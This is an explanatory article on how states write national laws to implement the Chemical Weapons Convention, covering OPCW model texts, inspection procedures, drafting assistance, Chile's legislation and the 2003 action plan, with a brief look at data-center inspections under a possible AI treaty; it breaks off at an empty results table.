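# Model laws and drafting help for arms control treaties, and the powers an AI implementing law would need

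## Why a treaty needs a national law

Implementing legislation is the national law that turns a state's treaty obligations into duties on people and companies. Arms control treaties depend on it when the things they control are privately held. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since 1997, is a well-documented example. It bans chemical weapons and, to verify compliance, provides for international inspections of ordinary commercial chemical plants in its 193 member states (States Parties). The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the body in The Hague that administers the treaty, helps governments write these laws and publishes adaptable model texts. The international agreements proposed for artificial intelligence (AI) would also need such laws, because much of the computing that trains and runs AI models takes place in privately owned data centers.

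A treaty is an agreement between states, and chemical companies are not parties to it. If a government has promised to report what its factories produce and a factory manager refuses to hand over the figures, the government is in breach of the treaty but the manager has broken no law. The OPCW cannot fine him, and the government's own officials usually cannot demand his documents or enter his factory without a statute that lets them. The OPCW says national measures matter so much under the CWC because the treaty's verification is intrusive and covers private enterprises as well as government sites.

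### Monist and dualist states

A country's constitution determines how much a ratified treaty changes its domestic law. In dualist systems, such as the United Kingdom's, ratification binds the state internationally but does not change domestic law until parliament passes an act. The UK Parliament passed the Chemical Weapons Act in 1996, before the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect for the UK on 29 April 1997. *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2016), an industry guide from UKNA, the UK office in charge of the treaty, describes the act as translating the convention into UK law. In monist systems, such as the Dutch one, a ratified and published treaty becomes part of domestic law, and a judge can apply its provisions directly if they are precise enough.

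A monist state needs a statute for penalties just as a dualist one does, because most legal systems forbid punishment unless a law defined the offence and the penalty beforehand. Most of the CWC's operative sentences begin with "each State Party shall", so a judge who applied them directly would find an instruction to pass a criminal law, but not the law itself. The treaty sets no prison term and names no court. Factory inspections raise a similar problem, because the treaty obliges the state to grant access but does not specify which official may insist on it if the factory refuses entry.

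Definitions are easier to borrow from a treaty. The OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025) describes states whose laws contain a catch-all clause giving terms defined in a treaty the same meaning in national law. If a state has neither its own definitions nor such a clause, the Technical Secretariat, the OPCW's permanent staff, asks the government to explain how its courts would treat the treaty's terms.

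The US constitution makes treaties part of the supreme law of the land, but the government still needed an act of Congress to make companies file declarations and admit inspectors under the CWC. The United States ratified the treaty on 25 April 1997, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that deals with the chemical industry under the treaty. The act followed on 21 October 1998, according to a notice in the Federal Register (1999), and the detailed regulations did not appear until 30 December 1999. For almost eighteen months, the United States had to give the OPCW declarations about private plants but had no CWC statute under which to collect them.

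### What Article VII requires

*Article VII* of the Chemical Weapons Convention, as published by the OPCW, contains the duty to legislate. Its first paragraph requires each state to adopt "the necessary measures" in accordance with its own constitutional processes. States can choose how they do this, but the paragraph specifies three things the measures must achieve.

Subparagraph (a) requires the state to prohibit "natural and legal persons", meaning people and bodies such as companies, from doing anything that the treaty forbids to states. The prohibition covers the state's territory and any other place under its jurisdiction, and it must include penal legislation. A careful drafter settles in the text whether "persons" includes people who work for the government. Sims (2003), in *The Importance of National Implementing Legislation for the Chemical Weapons Convention*, recounts how the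 British bill gained a clause on this during a public consultation that began in 1995. The clause's supporters wanted to make certain that defence scientists, soldiers and ministers could not use government service as an excuse. Section 37 of the act now applies its provisions to people in the service of the Crown as to everyone else. Australia and Canada had already enacted similar clauses.

Under subparagraph (b), the state must "not permit" prohibited activity in any place under its control. Sims reads this as a duty to take active steps. He argues that the CWC's standard is as strict as that of the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention, which obliges states to "prohibit and prevent", although he concedes that the CWC's standard does not include the word "prevent". The reading seems right, if only because Article VI, discussed below, tells states to "ensure" that toxic chemicals serve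 permitted purposes, which a state can hardly do without enforcing its ban.

Subparagraph (c) extends the penal law to the state's nationals wherever they are. A chemist who makes nerve agent abroad must be liable under the law of his own country. The subparagraph covers only natural persons, so it does not apply to a company that breaks the ban abroad. Each state decides, within the limits of international law, whether to extend its law to what its companies do in other countries.

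These prosecutions need witnesses and evidence from other countries, so paragraph 2 requires states to cooperate and give one another legal assistance. Paragraph 3 requires them to put protecting people and the environment first in everything they do to carry out the treaty.

Paragraph 4 requires each state to designate or establish a National Authority, the government body that deals with the OPCW and other member states, and to notify the OPCW of it when the treaty takes effect for that state. The treaty does not prescribe the authority's size or structure. According to the OPCW, one or two officials inside an existing ministry can be enough for a country with little or no chemical industry to declare, while a country with a large one may need a separate agency. The OPCW's *National Implementation Framework* (2019), a planning guide for governments, adds that the authority is mainly a coordinator,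 because customs, police, health and industry ministries are each responsible for part of the work. The tasks of India's authority, according to the explanatory text to its implementing law on the legal database Indian Kanoon, include collecting data, checking declarations for accuracy and completeness, negotiating agreements about particular facilities, coordinating inspections and protecting confidential information. By July 2025, only Somalia had not yet named an authority.

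Paragraph 5 requires the state to inform the OPCW of the laws and administrative measures it has adopted, so the organization can see which promises the state has put into law. Paragraph 6 requires the state to keep secret what it receives in confidence from the OPCW, and paragraph 7 requires it to cooperate with the organization and assist the Technical Secretariat.

### Article VI and the chemical industry

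Article VII deals mostly with forbidden acts, but the law must also cover lawful business because of *Article VI*, available on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site. Article VI confirms that states may make and use toxic chemicals for permitted purposes. Paragraph 2 obliges each state to ensure that such chemicals are developed, produced, kept, traded and used only for those purposes.

The duty covers more than the chemicals the treaty lists. The CWC sorts chemicals of particular concern into three Schedules. Roughly, Schedule 1 holds those with little or no peaceful use, Schedule 2 those with limited commercial use, and Schedule 3 those that industry uses in large quantities. The Schedules determine how closely inspectors watch a plant. They do not limit the ban, as Sims stresses, because any toxic chemical becomes a chemical weapon if someone intends it for a prohibited purpose.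 A national law that mentioned only scheduled chemicals would therefore not cover every weapon the treaty bans.

Three later paragraphs create most of the burden on companies. Each state must make an initial declaration within 30 days of the treaty entering into force for that state (paragraph 7), make further declarations every year (paragraph 8), and grant inspectors access to facilities (paragraph 9). These duties fall on the state, but the figures it must declare and the buildings it must open may belong to someone else. Paragraphs 10 and 11 give those owners some protection by requiring inspectors to avoid undue intrusion and states to apply the article without hampering economic or technological development.

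### Initial and additional measures

Articles VI and VII leave a good deal to judgment, and in 2013 the member states agreed on criteria by which the Technical Secretariat would monitor national laws. At their core are seven initial measures, the minimum for a state that has neither chemical weapons nor any chemical plant that it must declare:

- definitions of the treaty's terms, such as "toxic chemical" and "precursor";
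- a control regime for scheduled and toxic chemicals, with reporting of imports and exports of the scheduled ones;
- a list of prohibited acts and activities;
- penalties for breaking the law;
- application of the penal law to nationals abroad;
- a legal basis on which ministries can issue more detailed regulations;
- the establishment of a National Authority.

A state with declarable plants needs additional measures, which depend on what its industry makes. The OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention National implementing legislation*, a checklist for legislators, sets these out in a separate table. They include licences for plants that make Schedule 1 chemicals, a requirement that companies report to the National Authority, access for inspectors, a duty on operators and staff to support an inspection, and protection of confidential information. The checklist leaves technical matters such as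 tonnage thresholds to regulations, which a government can usually change faster than a statute.

Most of the initial measures prohibit certain acts. The additional measures require law-abiding companies to give access to their records and premises, which is politically harder to get through a parliament.

Any member state may request a challenge inspection of any site in another member state, declared or not, with as little as 12 hours' notice. Under the OPCW's criteria, access for challenge inspectors is one of the additional measures, so a country with no declarable industry could satisfy all seven initial measures and still lack the power to let a challenge team onto private property. No state has ever requested a challenge inspection, so this gap has not yet caused a problem.

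### One inspection, from declaration to exit

A routine inspection shows where the legal powers must lie. On the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, the treaty's *Verification Annex, Part II* sets out the rules for inspections in general, and *Verification Annex, Part IX* sets out the rules for plants that make ordinary, unscheduled organic chemicals. Suppose a British company made 900 tonnes of such chemicals last year.

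The threshold for declaration is 200 tonnes, so the UK must include the site in the list it updates within 90 days of the start of each year. The entry gives the owner, the address, the main activities, the approximate number of plants and a production range, here "under 1,000 tonnes". Only the company knows most of this, so the state first needs the power to make companies report early enough for officials to check the figures and pass them on, and to make them keep the supporting records.

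Next the Technical Secretariat picks sites at random, with weights for geography and the character of each plant. The annex limits the combined number of these inspections and Schedule 3 plant inspections in any one country each year to three plus 5 per cent of the sites declared in the two classes, or to 20, whichever is lower. A country with 100 such sites can receive eight inspections, and one with 340 or more can receive 20. Selection requires no domestic power because it happens in The Hague.

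The government receives notice at least 120 hours before the inspection team arrives at the plant and has one hour to acknowledge it. The British National Authority telephones the company at once and confirms in writing. The law must therefore already specify which office receives the notice and which may act on it.

The inspectors then land at an airport that the state has designated in advance. They need multiple-entry visas valid for at least two years, which the state must have issued beforehand. They have much the same immunities as diplomats. The police may not arrest them, their papers are inviolable, and their equipment is exempt from customs duty. Immigration, customs and criminal law ordinarily apply to any visitor, so the state needs legal authority to make each of these exceptions. British officials check the team's passports, written mandate and sealed equipment, and must get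 the inspectors to the plant within 12 hours of landing.

At the plant, company staff brief the team for no more than three hours before the inspection begins. The inspectors check that the declaration is accurate and that nobody on the site is making Schedule 1 chemicals. They may visit the declared plants, but the treaty's managed access rules let the company cover unrelated equipment or log off unrelated computers. They may see other parts of the site as far as they and the state agree. The state needs a power of entry that holds even if the owner objects, which raises questions about warrants and escorts.

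Besides walking around the plant, the team compares the declaration with production records, invoices, delivery notes and stock counts. It may interview staff in the presence of government representatives and ask for samples, which the plant's own workers take. Somebody in the company must therefore have a duty to produce the documents, be available for questions and draw the samples. What the team learns may be commercially valuable, so the British act makes unauthorised disclosure of information obtained under it a crime, with defined exceptions.

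The inspection ends after 24 hours unless the two sides agree to extend it. The inspectors then have up to 24 more hours to write their preliminary findings, which the company and the National Authority can correct before signature. Officials check that the team has erased its hard drives and is not taking any papers without the plant's consent before escorting it back to the airport.

The state may need its powers again after the inspectors leave. If they found an undeclared plant or badly wrong figures, the state must be able to make the company correct its declaration. A more serious finding, which the OPCW calls an uncertainty, results when missing records or insufficient access prevented the team from verifying the site. Such findings are very rare. The British guide warns that an uncertainty suggests to every other member that the inspected state is not complying with the treaty, even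 though the fault may lie in a single company's filing. It adds that the company could be prosecuted under section 22 of the act for inadequate records or under section 25 for refusing sufficient access.

### The same promise for data centers

An AI agreement could call for similar inspections, carried out by an international inspectorate in the data centers where companies train or run large models. No such agreement appears to be in force as of October 2026. The state where the data center stands, the host state, would make the promise, although it may neither own the building nor operate anything in it. The CWC partly addresses this problem, since Article VI bases the duty to open a plant on territory, jurisdiction and control, whoever the owner is. Part II of the annex even covers a site on a member's territory that a non-member state controls. The member must take "all necessary measures"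 to get the inspectors in and, if it fails, must demonstrate that it took them. A government could hardly use that defense for a commercial building that its own parliament can regulate. Data centers add a complication because tenants rent the capacity, perhaps from another country, and a tenant may be the only one who knows what the machines are computing. A power of entry would get inspectors to the machines, but finding out what ran on them could require a legal duty on the tenant too, and the host state may have trouble enforcing its law against a tenant with no presence on its territory.

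## How the OPCW helps a state write its law

Each government has to write its own statute, but the OPCW can help. The treaty requires the Technical Secretariat to give member states technical assistance, as the OPCW's *National Implementation Measures (Article VII)* (2015) notes. For legislation, this assistance consists of sample texts, comments on drafts, and meetings for the officials and politicians who have to get a bill passed.

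### The model texts

The OPCW's *Model Decree on the Establishment of a National Authority* (2008) is the narrowest of the sample texts, because it only sets up a National Authority. Its 16 articles are meant for a country that already has an implementing law. The opening lines leave a space for that law's number and date, and later articles refer to it.

The decree splits the National Authority into a board, which makes the decisions, and an executive office, which does the daily work. The OPCW suggests 13 board members: eight from ministries and one each from the police, customs, a university, the chamber of commerce and the chemical industry's association. The board proposes draft laws and comments on those written by others. The executive office corresponds with the OPCW, submits the national declarations, keeps a register of regulated activities and accompanies inspectors. It may also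 require any person or company to supply relevant information. In most legal systems, a decree can impose such a duty only if a statute authorizes it, which is one reason the decree cannot replace a law.

States have departed from this plan in many ways, and the OPCW describes some of them in the decree's endnotes. France made its foreign minister the National Authority and divided the rest of the work among the ministers for defence, the interior, industry and customs. Belarus has a commission of experts instead of an executive office. Panama put the office in its health ministry, and Bolivia put it in the defence ministry.

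The OPCW's *National Legislation Implementation Kit for the Chemical Weapons Convention* (August 2010) provides sample wording for a whole statute in 22 pages. Its seven chapters cover definitions; the National Authority; controls on chemicals; international inspections; forfeiture, confidentiality and legal assistance; criminal offences; and final provisions. It leaves out only the special problems of states that are destroying declared chemical weapons.

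Many of the kit's 51 footnotes cite the treaty paragraph behind a clause, and others give the state a choice. For example, a state may exempt laboratories that make less than 100 grams of Schedule 1 chemicals a year for research, medical or pharmaceutical purposes. It may also require licences for Schedule 2 chemicals, where the sample text requires only declarations. In a few footnotes, the OPCW concedes that a clause goes further than the treaty's wording. For instance, the treaty does not expressly require companies to keep Schedule 1 chemicals physically secure, but the OPCW derives that duty from Article VI. A minister defending the bill can therefore see which clauses the treaty expressly requires and which are more open to negotiation.

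In May 2014 the OPCW published a shorter version, the *National Legislation Implementation Kit for the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2014), subtitled "Initial measures". It follows the seven measures that the member states had agreed on the year before, and it has 28 articles in ten pages. It replaces the detailed chapters on declarations and inspections with three articles on regulations that a ministry or other authority can issue later. Regulations on industrial declarations and licences are to follow only "should the circumstances require", which suits a country with no plants to declare. Regulations on challenge inspections and confidential information don't have that condition. The 2014 kit therefore goes some way towards closing the gap over challenge inspections described earlier, but it closes the gap only if the drafter chooses "shall" over "is authorized to". The sample text offers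 both, and an authority that is only authorized to make the regulations may never do so.

The OPCW also has an online directory of model implementing legislation. For each required measure, it gives the obligation behind it, sample statutory wording, commentary and references to the treaty. It comes with a compendium of laws that member states have enacted. The directory and compendium are probably more convenient than the kits for a drafter who needs a single clause for an existing act.

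### A template with a disclaimer

Both kits open with the same legal notice. The clauses are "not meant as model provisions for inclusion in national drafts of legislation", and the OPCW offers them to illustrate how national law can carry out the treaty. They are not legal advice, and the organization accepts no liability for them. The only authentic legal references are the treaty and the decisions that the OPCW's policy-making organs adopt under it. The OPCW does not explain the notice further, but the last point suggests a motive. The Secretariat has no power to interpret the treaty for its members, and without the notice a government with a defective law might argue that it had enacted what the Secretariat told it to.

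Drafters use the kits as templates anyway, understandably, because the clauses are in finished statutory language with a bracketed space for the name of the state. One footnote in the 2010 kit refers to the kit's own "model language". *Promoting national implementation of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Walsh, Renaudin and colleagues, 2025), a statement by two non-governmental organizations to the annual conference of member states, urged governments to make full use of model legislation.

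No government could enact either kit as it stands, though, because a drafter has to fill in the blanks. Most of the offences in the 2010 kit follow one pattern: any person who does the forbidden thing with [level of intent] commits an offence and faces imprisonment for [period of time], a fine of between [amount] and [amount], or both.

The level of intent required for an offence matters most for ordinary companies. The OPCW suggests four possibilities: "intentionally, knowingly, recklessly, or with gross negligence". Suppose the British plant in the earlier example made 900 tonnes of organic chemicals and a clerk reported 190, which is below the threshold for declaration. If the law required intent, the prosecutor would have to show that someone meant to hide the production, but if it also covered gross negligence, a sufficiently careless mistake would be a crime. The treaty does not specify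 which level to use, and criminal codes differ in how they define these states of mind and which of them they punish.

Prison terms and fines are blank for a similar reason. A country's courts expect the penalty for possessing nerve agent to fit with the country's penalties for murder, terrorism and illegal explosives, and no single figure could do that in 193 countries. A fine set in a fixed currency would also go out of date. For failing to file declarations and for obstructing verification, the OPCW advises states to consider a wide range of penalties, because each of these offences covers many kinds of behavior.

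The blank [competent authority] is probably the easiest to get wrong, because its meaning changes from clause to clause. In one it means whoever can issue regulations, in another the office that grants licences, and in another the body that appoints escorts for the inspectors. A footnote suggests the police as the authority to receive reports of found chemicals. A drafter who inserted the same ministry throughout would give that ministry powers that the constitution may reserve for the head of government, and duties that it has no staff to carry out.

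Both kits omit some provisions without marking the gap in brackets, so a drafter who only filled in the blanks would miss them. A footnote says that "person" should include companies, but neither kit has a clause like section 37 of the British act, which applies the law to people in government service.

### From request to enactment

Before drafting a law, a government has to find out what its existing laws cover. Even a country with no chemical weapons act is likely to have a customs code, rules on poisons and a penal code, which may already contain some of the powers it needs. In its National Implementation Framework, the OPCW recommends that the National Authority first study the country's security situation and chemical industry, then list the ministries and companies concerned, and then compare existing measures with a checklist. The result is a two- or three-year action plan with an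 agency, a budget and a deadline for each task.

The survey can be difficult. Some governments have told the OPCW that they have no complete overview of their own laws on the subject, partly because other ministries do not tell the National Authority when they change them.

The Verification Research, Training and Information Centre (VERTIC), a London non-governmental organization, helps with this stage and the next. Officials can use its survey templates for the CWC and the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention (BWC) to check their country's laws against each treaty. The templates also take account of Resolution 1540, which obliges all states to have laws keeping weapons of mass destruction from non-state actors, and of treaties on aviation, shipping, terrorism and international crimes. A separate form summarizes the gaps and recommends changes. VERTIC kept this method in-house until it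 published the templates after a major revision in 2020, which the Norwegian foreign ministry funded.

VERTIC also helps governments draft the law. According to its *Legislative assistance to implement the CWC*, it offers this help free of charge, remotely or in the country's capital, and in coordination with the OPCW. VERTIC's *National Implementation Measures* goes somewhat beyond the OPCW's minimum, recommending controls that extend to dual-use equipment, software and technology, meaning items with both civilian and weapons uses. A government that wants the shortest bill it can get through parliament should agree with its advisers early in the process which standard to follow.

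Once a government has a draft law, it can ask the Technical Secretariat to review it. The Secretariat compares each provision with the treaty, points out gaps and inconsistencies, and checks that the draft covers all seven initial measures. It may then hold a national legislative review forum, where its staff and the country's delegates go through its written comments and agree on next steps. The government does not have to follow the comments, but it has some reason to, because after enactment the Secretariat decides whether to record the law as covering all of the initial measures or only some.

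The draft then goes to the other ministries. The National Authority arranges the consultations, answers questions about the treaty and tries to get the bill onto the legislative agenda. The customs service will have to collect the trade figures and the justice ministry will have views on the penalties, so the draft is likely to change. Sending the Secretariat any substantial changes would be sensible, since a clause may no longer meet the treaty's requirements after a compromise.

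For the last stage, the OPCW has a program aimed at politicians. Its *Call for Expressions of Interest for the Influential Visitors Programme* (2025) invites states whose bills have been through ministry review and are before parliament or about to reach it. A state can nominate one senior official from the National Authority and up to four other people, such as ministers, committee chairs or heads of industry associations. The group spends three days in The Hague at the OPCW's expense. Its members must present a road map for adopting the bill, and the OPCW expects them to promote the treaty at home.

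### A year of assistance

The OPCW reports that from August 2024 to July 2025 its Secretariat reviewed draft or existing legislation from six states and answered questions from two about their drafts. It also held legislative review forums for Namibia and for Sao Tome and Principe. In April 2025, 23 African states without comprehensive laws attended a regional conference. Delegates acted out scenarios to see why a prosecutor would need such a law and practised answering people who think it unnecessary.

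Five new mentoring partnerships, involving ten states, were also discussed. In a mentoring partnership, a National Authority with a good record advises another through an exchange of visits. India and Kenya exchanged visits during the year, as did Malaysia and Sri Lanka, and the United States and Guatemala. In July 2025 the Influential Visitors Programme brought four decision makers from the Marshall Islands to The Hague, including three members of parliament. This was only the program's seventh session, though it had been running since at least September 2018.

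Much of this effort goes into persuasion. The OPCW's account of why states have no law suggests that this is right, since a better kit would do little for a bill that has been stuck with a minister for years. Some governments have more pressing priorities. In others, an election brings in ministers who have never heard of the treaty, the ministries disagree, or the official who knew the file leaves. Only "a few countries" report that they lack the expertise to prepare a draft. Of the 27 states with no implementing law on record in July 2025, 25 had told the OPCW that they had a draft, although the Gambia, Niger and Somalia had abandoned theirs and planned to start again.

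### One act, several amendments or a combined act

VERTIC offers governments three ways to put the CWC into law: an act for that treaty alone, amendments to existing laws, or one act covering several treaties. The kits take the first form, but nothing in the treaty favors it.

Australia's *Chemical Weapons (Prohibition) Act 1994* is an example of a single act. It has more than a hundred sections, including rules on permits, inspectors' immunities and secrecy, and it reproduces the convention in a schedule. A company or a judge can find the duty, the definition and the treaty text in one place. The drawback is that the government of a country with little chemical industry may find it hard to prioritize a separate bill on such a specialized subject.

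Amending existing laws makes use of institutions that already work. The state adds new offences to its penal code, a duty to report imports to its customs act, and a power of entry for international inspectors to an industrial safety law. This can be quicker, but the OPCW reports that some states cannot put all of the treaty's definitions into their laws because of their drafting style, or because the law concerned is a penal code that covers every crime in the country. A shortened definition of a chemical weapon that left out purpose or quantity could easily ban too much or too little. The amendments may also reach parliament at different times, and a state that passed only the criminal part would ban chemical weapons but have no means of collecting its declarations.

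A combined act covers chemical and biological weapons together, and sometimes nuclear and radiological ones as well. Parliament has to take up the subject only once, and the same police and customs officers would often enforce both sets of rules. But the BWC has no equivalent of the OPCW and no routine inspections, so a combined act needs to make clear which chapters apply only to chemicals. A dispute over the biological part, such as controls on hospital laboratories, can also delay the chemical part. The choice of route probably matters less than checking the resulting law against every initial measure, since a state can leave a gap by any of the three routes.

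### Chile

Chile chose a combined act, and its case shows that the process can take a long time even when help is available. According to the OPCW's page on the country, Chile ratified the CWC on 12 July 1996, and the treaty took effect for it on 29 April 1997. The OPCW helped it develop and finalize a draft law in early 2017, almost twenty years later.

The OPCW's *Delegation from Chile Gains Insights to Help Advance National Implementation of CWC* (2018) reports that a Chilean delegation then visited the OPCW in The Hague from 12 to 14 September 2018. The delegation consisted of three members of the Chamber of Deputies, the minister of defence's chief of staff and the head of the ministry's chemical and biological weapons department. Its leader, Osvaldo Urrutia, assured the Director-General that parliament was determined to adopt the bill by the end of the year.

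Chile's bill took almost two years. Parliamentarians for Global Action (PGA), an international network of legislators, followed it because one of its members, the deputy Tucapel Jiménez, was promoting the subject. PGA's *Chile BWC/CWC Update* reports that the Chamber's defence committee approved the bill. The Senate then amended it, and the Chamber accepted the changes unanimously on 2 July 2020, according to PGA's *Chile passes implementing legislation for the Chemical Weapons Convention*. The executive promulgated the act, the Ministerio de Defensa Nacional's *Ley 21250* (2020), on 7 August and published it on 17 August, but it did not take effect until 18 February 2021.

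The act still needed regulations. On 20 November 2020 UNLIREC, the UN's regional disarmament centre for Latin America and the Caribbean, held a workshop on the biological side of the act for the officials drafting the regulations. More than 50 people took part. The resulting 52-page decree, the Ministerio de Defensa Nacional's *Aprueba Reglamento de la Ley N° 21.250* (2023), is dated 2 March 2022, but the official gazette did not publish it until 21 December 2023. By then, nearly seven years had passed since the OPCW helped with the draft, and the act had been in force for almost three years without its detailed rules.

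The Government of Chile later said that it had adopted the law with the Secretariat's "valuable support". Diplomats tend to thank international organizations, so this is weak evidence of how much the help mattered. Still, the sequence of events suggests that the OPCW's involvement in 2017 and 2018 gave the bill some momentum after two decades without a comprehensive law. The delay after the visit came in parliament, whose timetable the OPCW did not control. The OPCW now lists Chile among the states whose laws cover all the initial measures.

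### Does borrowed text fit?

A sample law written in The Hague has to work in countries with very different courts and constitutions, and critics of copying such laws doubt that it can. In a statement, Walsh and colleagues argue that direct help fitted to each state works best, because every state has a unique legal system and its own domestic difficulties. They have an interest in this conclusion, since three of the four work for VERTIC, which offers such help, and the statement suggests that governments fund civil society organizations that do this work.

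Some clauses in the 2010 kit do not fit every legal system. One treats anyone who conspires to commit an offence as having committed it, but many civil-law countries have no general crime of conspiracy. Another gives the new act priority over any conflicting law. A later statute could override that clause in a country where parliament cannot bind its successors, and an ordinary act cannot prevail over the constitution where the constitution is supreme.

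Shortening a model law creates problems too. Under both kits, a person who refuses to consent to an international inspection is not guilty of obstruction unless a court has issued a search warrant. The 2010 kit sets out who applies for the warrant and when the court must grant it, but the shorter 2014 kit omits this procedure. A state that enacted the 2014 text word for word could not punish a refusal unless its general law already provided a procedure or it added one by regulation.

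These are arguments against copying without checking, and the OPCW would presumably agree, given its legal notice. In December 2009, before either kit appeared, member states asked the Secretariat for help that was "tailor-made and systematic", and a review conference repeated the idea in 2013. The OPCW says that the criteria adopted that year, which show what each state is missing, have let it move from a "one-size-fits-all" approach to a tailored one, and that this has already had a favorable effect on national laws. That effect is plausible but unproven, because the OPCW does not compare states that received tailored help with states that did not.

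Walsh and colleagues still want states to use the models. They expect wider use to make national laws more alike, which matters because the treaty relies on states to help one another with prosecutions. The sensible compromise is for each state to keep the treaty's definitions and prohibitions as close to the original wording as local drafting allows, and to write its own provisions on penalties, warrants and the division of powers. That takes longer than filling in a form. At the 2024–25 rate of six states a year, the Secretariat would need more than ten years to review one text from each of the 63 states that still lacked at least one initial measure. The pace also depends on how many of those states ask for a review.

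## The 2003 action plan and what followed

A government with no interest in passing a law is unlikely to ask the OPCW for help in drafting one. In October 2003 the member states tried to deal with this by agreeing to pass the laws the treaty required within two years. By the OPCW's count, about two thirds of them missed the deadline.

### The position after six years

The CWC had been in force for six and a half years when the member states set the deadline. *Доклад о плане действий по выполнению обязательств согласно статье VII* (2005), the Russian edition of the OPCW's progress report on the action plan, gives figures for the period. The treaty had 154 parties in October 2003, and 94 of them (61 per cent) had told the OPCW what laws and administrative measures they had adopted, as paragraph 5 of Article VII requires. Only 51 (33 per cent) had laws covering the key areas. The other 103 had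 no law, had a law with gaps, or had not told the OPCW about their laws.

The number of adequate laws had been rising, from 39 in October 2002, but so had the number of parties. The OPCW (2004) counted eleven new members in 2003, and each one that joined without a law added to the backlog. Secretariat staff made 18 visits that year to advise governments on legislation, and in November legal experts from 42 member states held the first meeting of a network for sharing advice. But governments had no common deadline for finishing their legislation.

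### How the plan worked

The proposal for a plan came out of a special session in April and May 2003, where member states reviewed the treaty's first years. The Conference of the States Parties, the annual meeting of all members, adopted the OPCW's *Plan of Action Regarding the Implementation of Article VII Obligations* (2003) on 24 October as decision C-8/DEC.16.

A state that still lacked a law would first tell the Secretariat what help it needed, preferably before 1 March 2004. States that could help were to come forward by the same date. Later that month the Secretariat would report to the Executive Council, a smaller governing body whose members the Conference elects. The report would cover the problems the Secretariat had found, the support states wanted and the support the OPCW and its members could give. Any state that asked would then get "sustained technical support" in setting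 up its National Authority and writing its laws.

Each state also had to set its own target dates for naming a National Authority, enacting the necessary legislation (including penal legislation) or adopting administrative measures, and sending the OPCW the full text. A monist state could instead describe the specific measures it had taken. The Conference separately urged states to check that their existing rules on the chemical trade were consistent with the treaty.

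The final date was the Conference's tenth session, in November 2005. Until then the Secretariat would report to every second session of the Council, and the Conference would review progress once, in 2004. At the 2005 session, the Conference would "consider and decide on any appropriate measures to be taken, if necessary", to ensure that every party complied with Article VII.

Much of the plan depended on goodwill. Each government chose the intermediate dates it considered realistic, and the Secretariat had to pay for its help from the approved budget and voluntary contributions. But the Conference set the deadline "without prejudice to the timelines set by the Convention", so a state could not claim that the plan had given it until 2005 to obey a treaty already in force.

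### The dispute over "appropriate measures"

Negotiators struggled to agree on what should happen to a state that missed the deadline. The public evidence comes from American diplomats, who were party to the argument. *Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC)* (2003), a cable the US embassy in The Hague sent to Washington on 14 October, describes the wording on noncompliance as the last substantive issue. On 9 October the OPCW's Director-General met the ambassadors of the United States, the United Kingdom, India and Iran, and they settled on "any necessary measures if appropriate". The Indian and Iranian ambassadors stressed that their capitals still had to approve it.

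The settlement did not last. The US embassy reported in a second cable, which summed up the Conference, that India and Iran had threatened at the start to block consensus on the plan. US ambassador Javits, members of his delegation and the diplomat brokering the text then met the Indian and Iranian delegations. They agreed that it was "imperative" for states to meet their obligations by the 2005 session, and that the Conference would then decide on appropriate measures if necessary. In exchange, the text would not refer, directly or indirectly, to Article XII, under which the Conference can restrict or suspend a member's rights. The embassy told Washington that this left three options open for 2005: more help, more time or punishment.

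The cables do not give India's and Iran's reasons. Iran probably was not trying to protect itself, since at the same session it asked the OPCW to correct its records to show that Iran's legislation covered all the key areas. It may have been more worried about a precedent for sanctions. These details may be unreliable, because the public versions of the cables are partial extracts and name different people as the diplomat brokering the text.

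### What happened at the deadline

The OPCW's last count before the deadline was on 17 October 2005, three weeks before the Conference met.

| | October 2002 | October 2003 | November 2004 | October 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States Parties | 145 | 154 | 166 | 174 |
| Had reported their measures to the OPCW | 70 (48%) | 94 (61%) | 96 (58%) | 105 (60%) |
| Had laws covering the key areas | 39 (27%) | 51 (33%) | 52 (31%) | 59 (34%) |
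| Drafts the Secretariat had proposed or commented on | 16 | 36 | 65 | 152 |

Only 59 of the 174 parties had laws covering the key areas, and some of these parties still needed detailed regulations to enforce their laws. Another 46 had reported measures that left gaps, usually because they did not control imports and exports of scheduled chemicals. The remaining 69 still had to adopt measures, and 27 states had not named a National Authority.

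In decision C-10/DEC.16, *Follow-up to the Plan of Action Regarding the Implementation of Article VII* (2005), the OPCW's Conference acknowledged "the success of the plan of action" and set new deadlines without penalizing the states that were behind. By the end of 2005, if possible, each of these states was to explain its difficulties and submit a plan for finishing the work before the Conference's next annual session. States without a National Authority had until the Council's forty-fifth session to name one, and states without implementing laws had until its forty-seventh to report the steps they had taken. Both sessions were in 2006.

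The Conference also decided that, for states that had no National Authority and had sent the OPCW no information, the Secretariat's technical assistance should concentrate on setting up an authority and on drafting and applying the law. The decision preserved the rights of all members to protection against chemical weapons and to cooperation in peaceful chemistry, so it was not a sanction.

If a state had still sent nothing by the forty-seventh session, the Council would consult it and "request it to take measures to redress the situation". Article XII uses similar words, and under it a member can lose some of its rights if it does not fulfil such a request from the Council within a specified time. The Conference did not specify a time in 2005, although the Council could presumably have done so. The Conference also promised again to consider "appropriate measures" at its next session. In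 2003 the stated purpose of such measures had been to ensure "compliance", a word in the title of Article XII, but in 2005 it was to ensure "fulfilment", which is milder.

Penalties would have been awkward in any case, since about two thirds of the parties lacked complete laws and most of the states deciding on sanctions would have been liable to them. Wars or a lack of trained drafters had also held some states back, and suspending their rights would not have helped with either. The threat of a penalty might have worked better on governments that had the means to pass a law and had not made time for it, but the Conference did not try to separate the two groups.

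### Annual reports and new criteria

The Conference took further decisions on Article VII in 2007 and 2008. On 4 December 2009 it adopted decision C-14/DEC.12, which still governs how the OPCW tracks the subject. According to the OPCW, the Conference strongly reaffirmed the duty to legislate, urged states to keep the organization informed of their progress and invited the Secretariat to publish annual reports on it. These reports name each country and give its status. This publicity seems to have become the main form of pressure, although a small state with no chemical industry may not care much about a poor entry, since few people outside The Hague read the reports.

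The member states changed the criteria for assessing national laws in 2013 because they considered the old ones obsolete and ineffective. Since then the Secretariat has placed every party in one of three groups, according to whether its laws cover all seven initial measures, some of them or none. Figures from before and after the change, such as the 59 states with adequate laws in 2005 and the 107 with all the initial measures in 2013, are therefore not directly comparable.

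### The results by 2025

| | 2013 | July 2024 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
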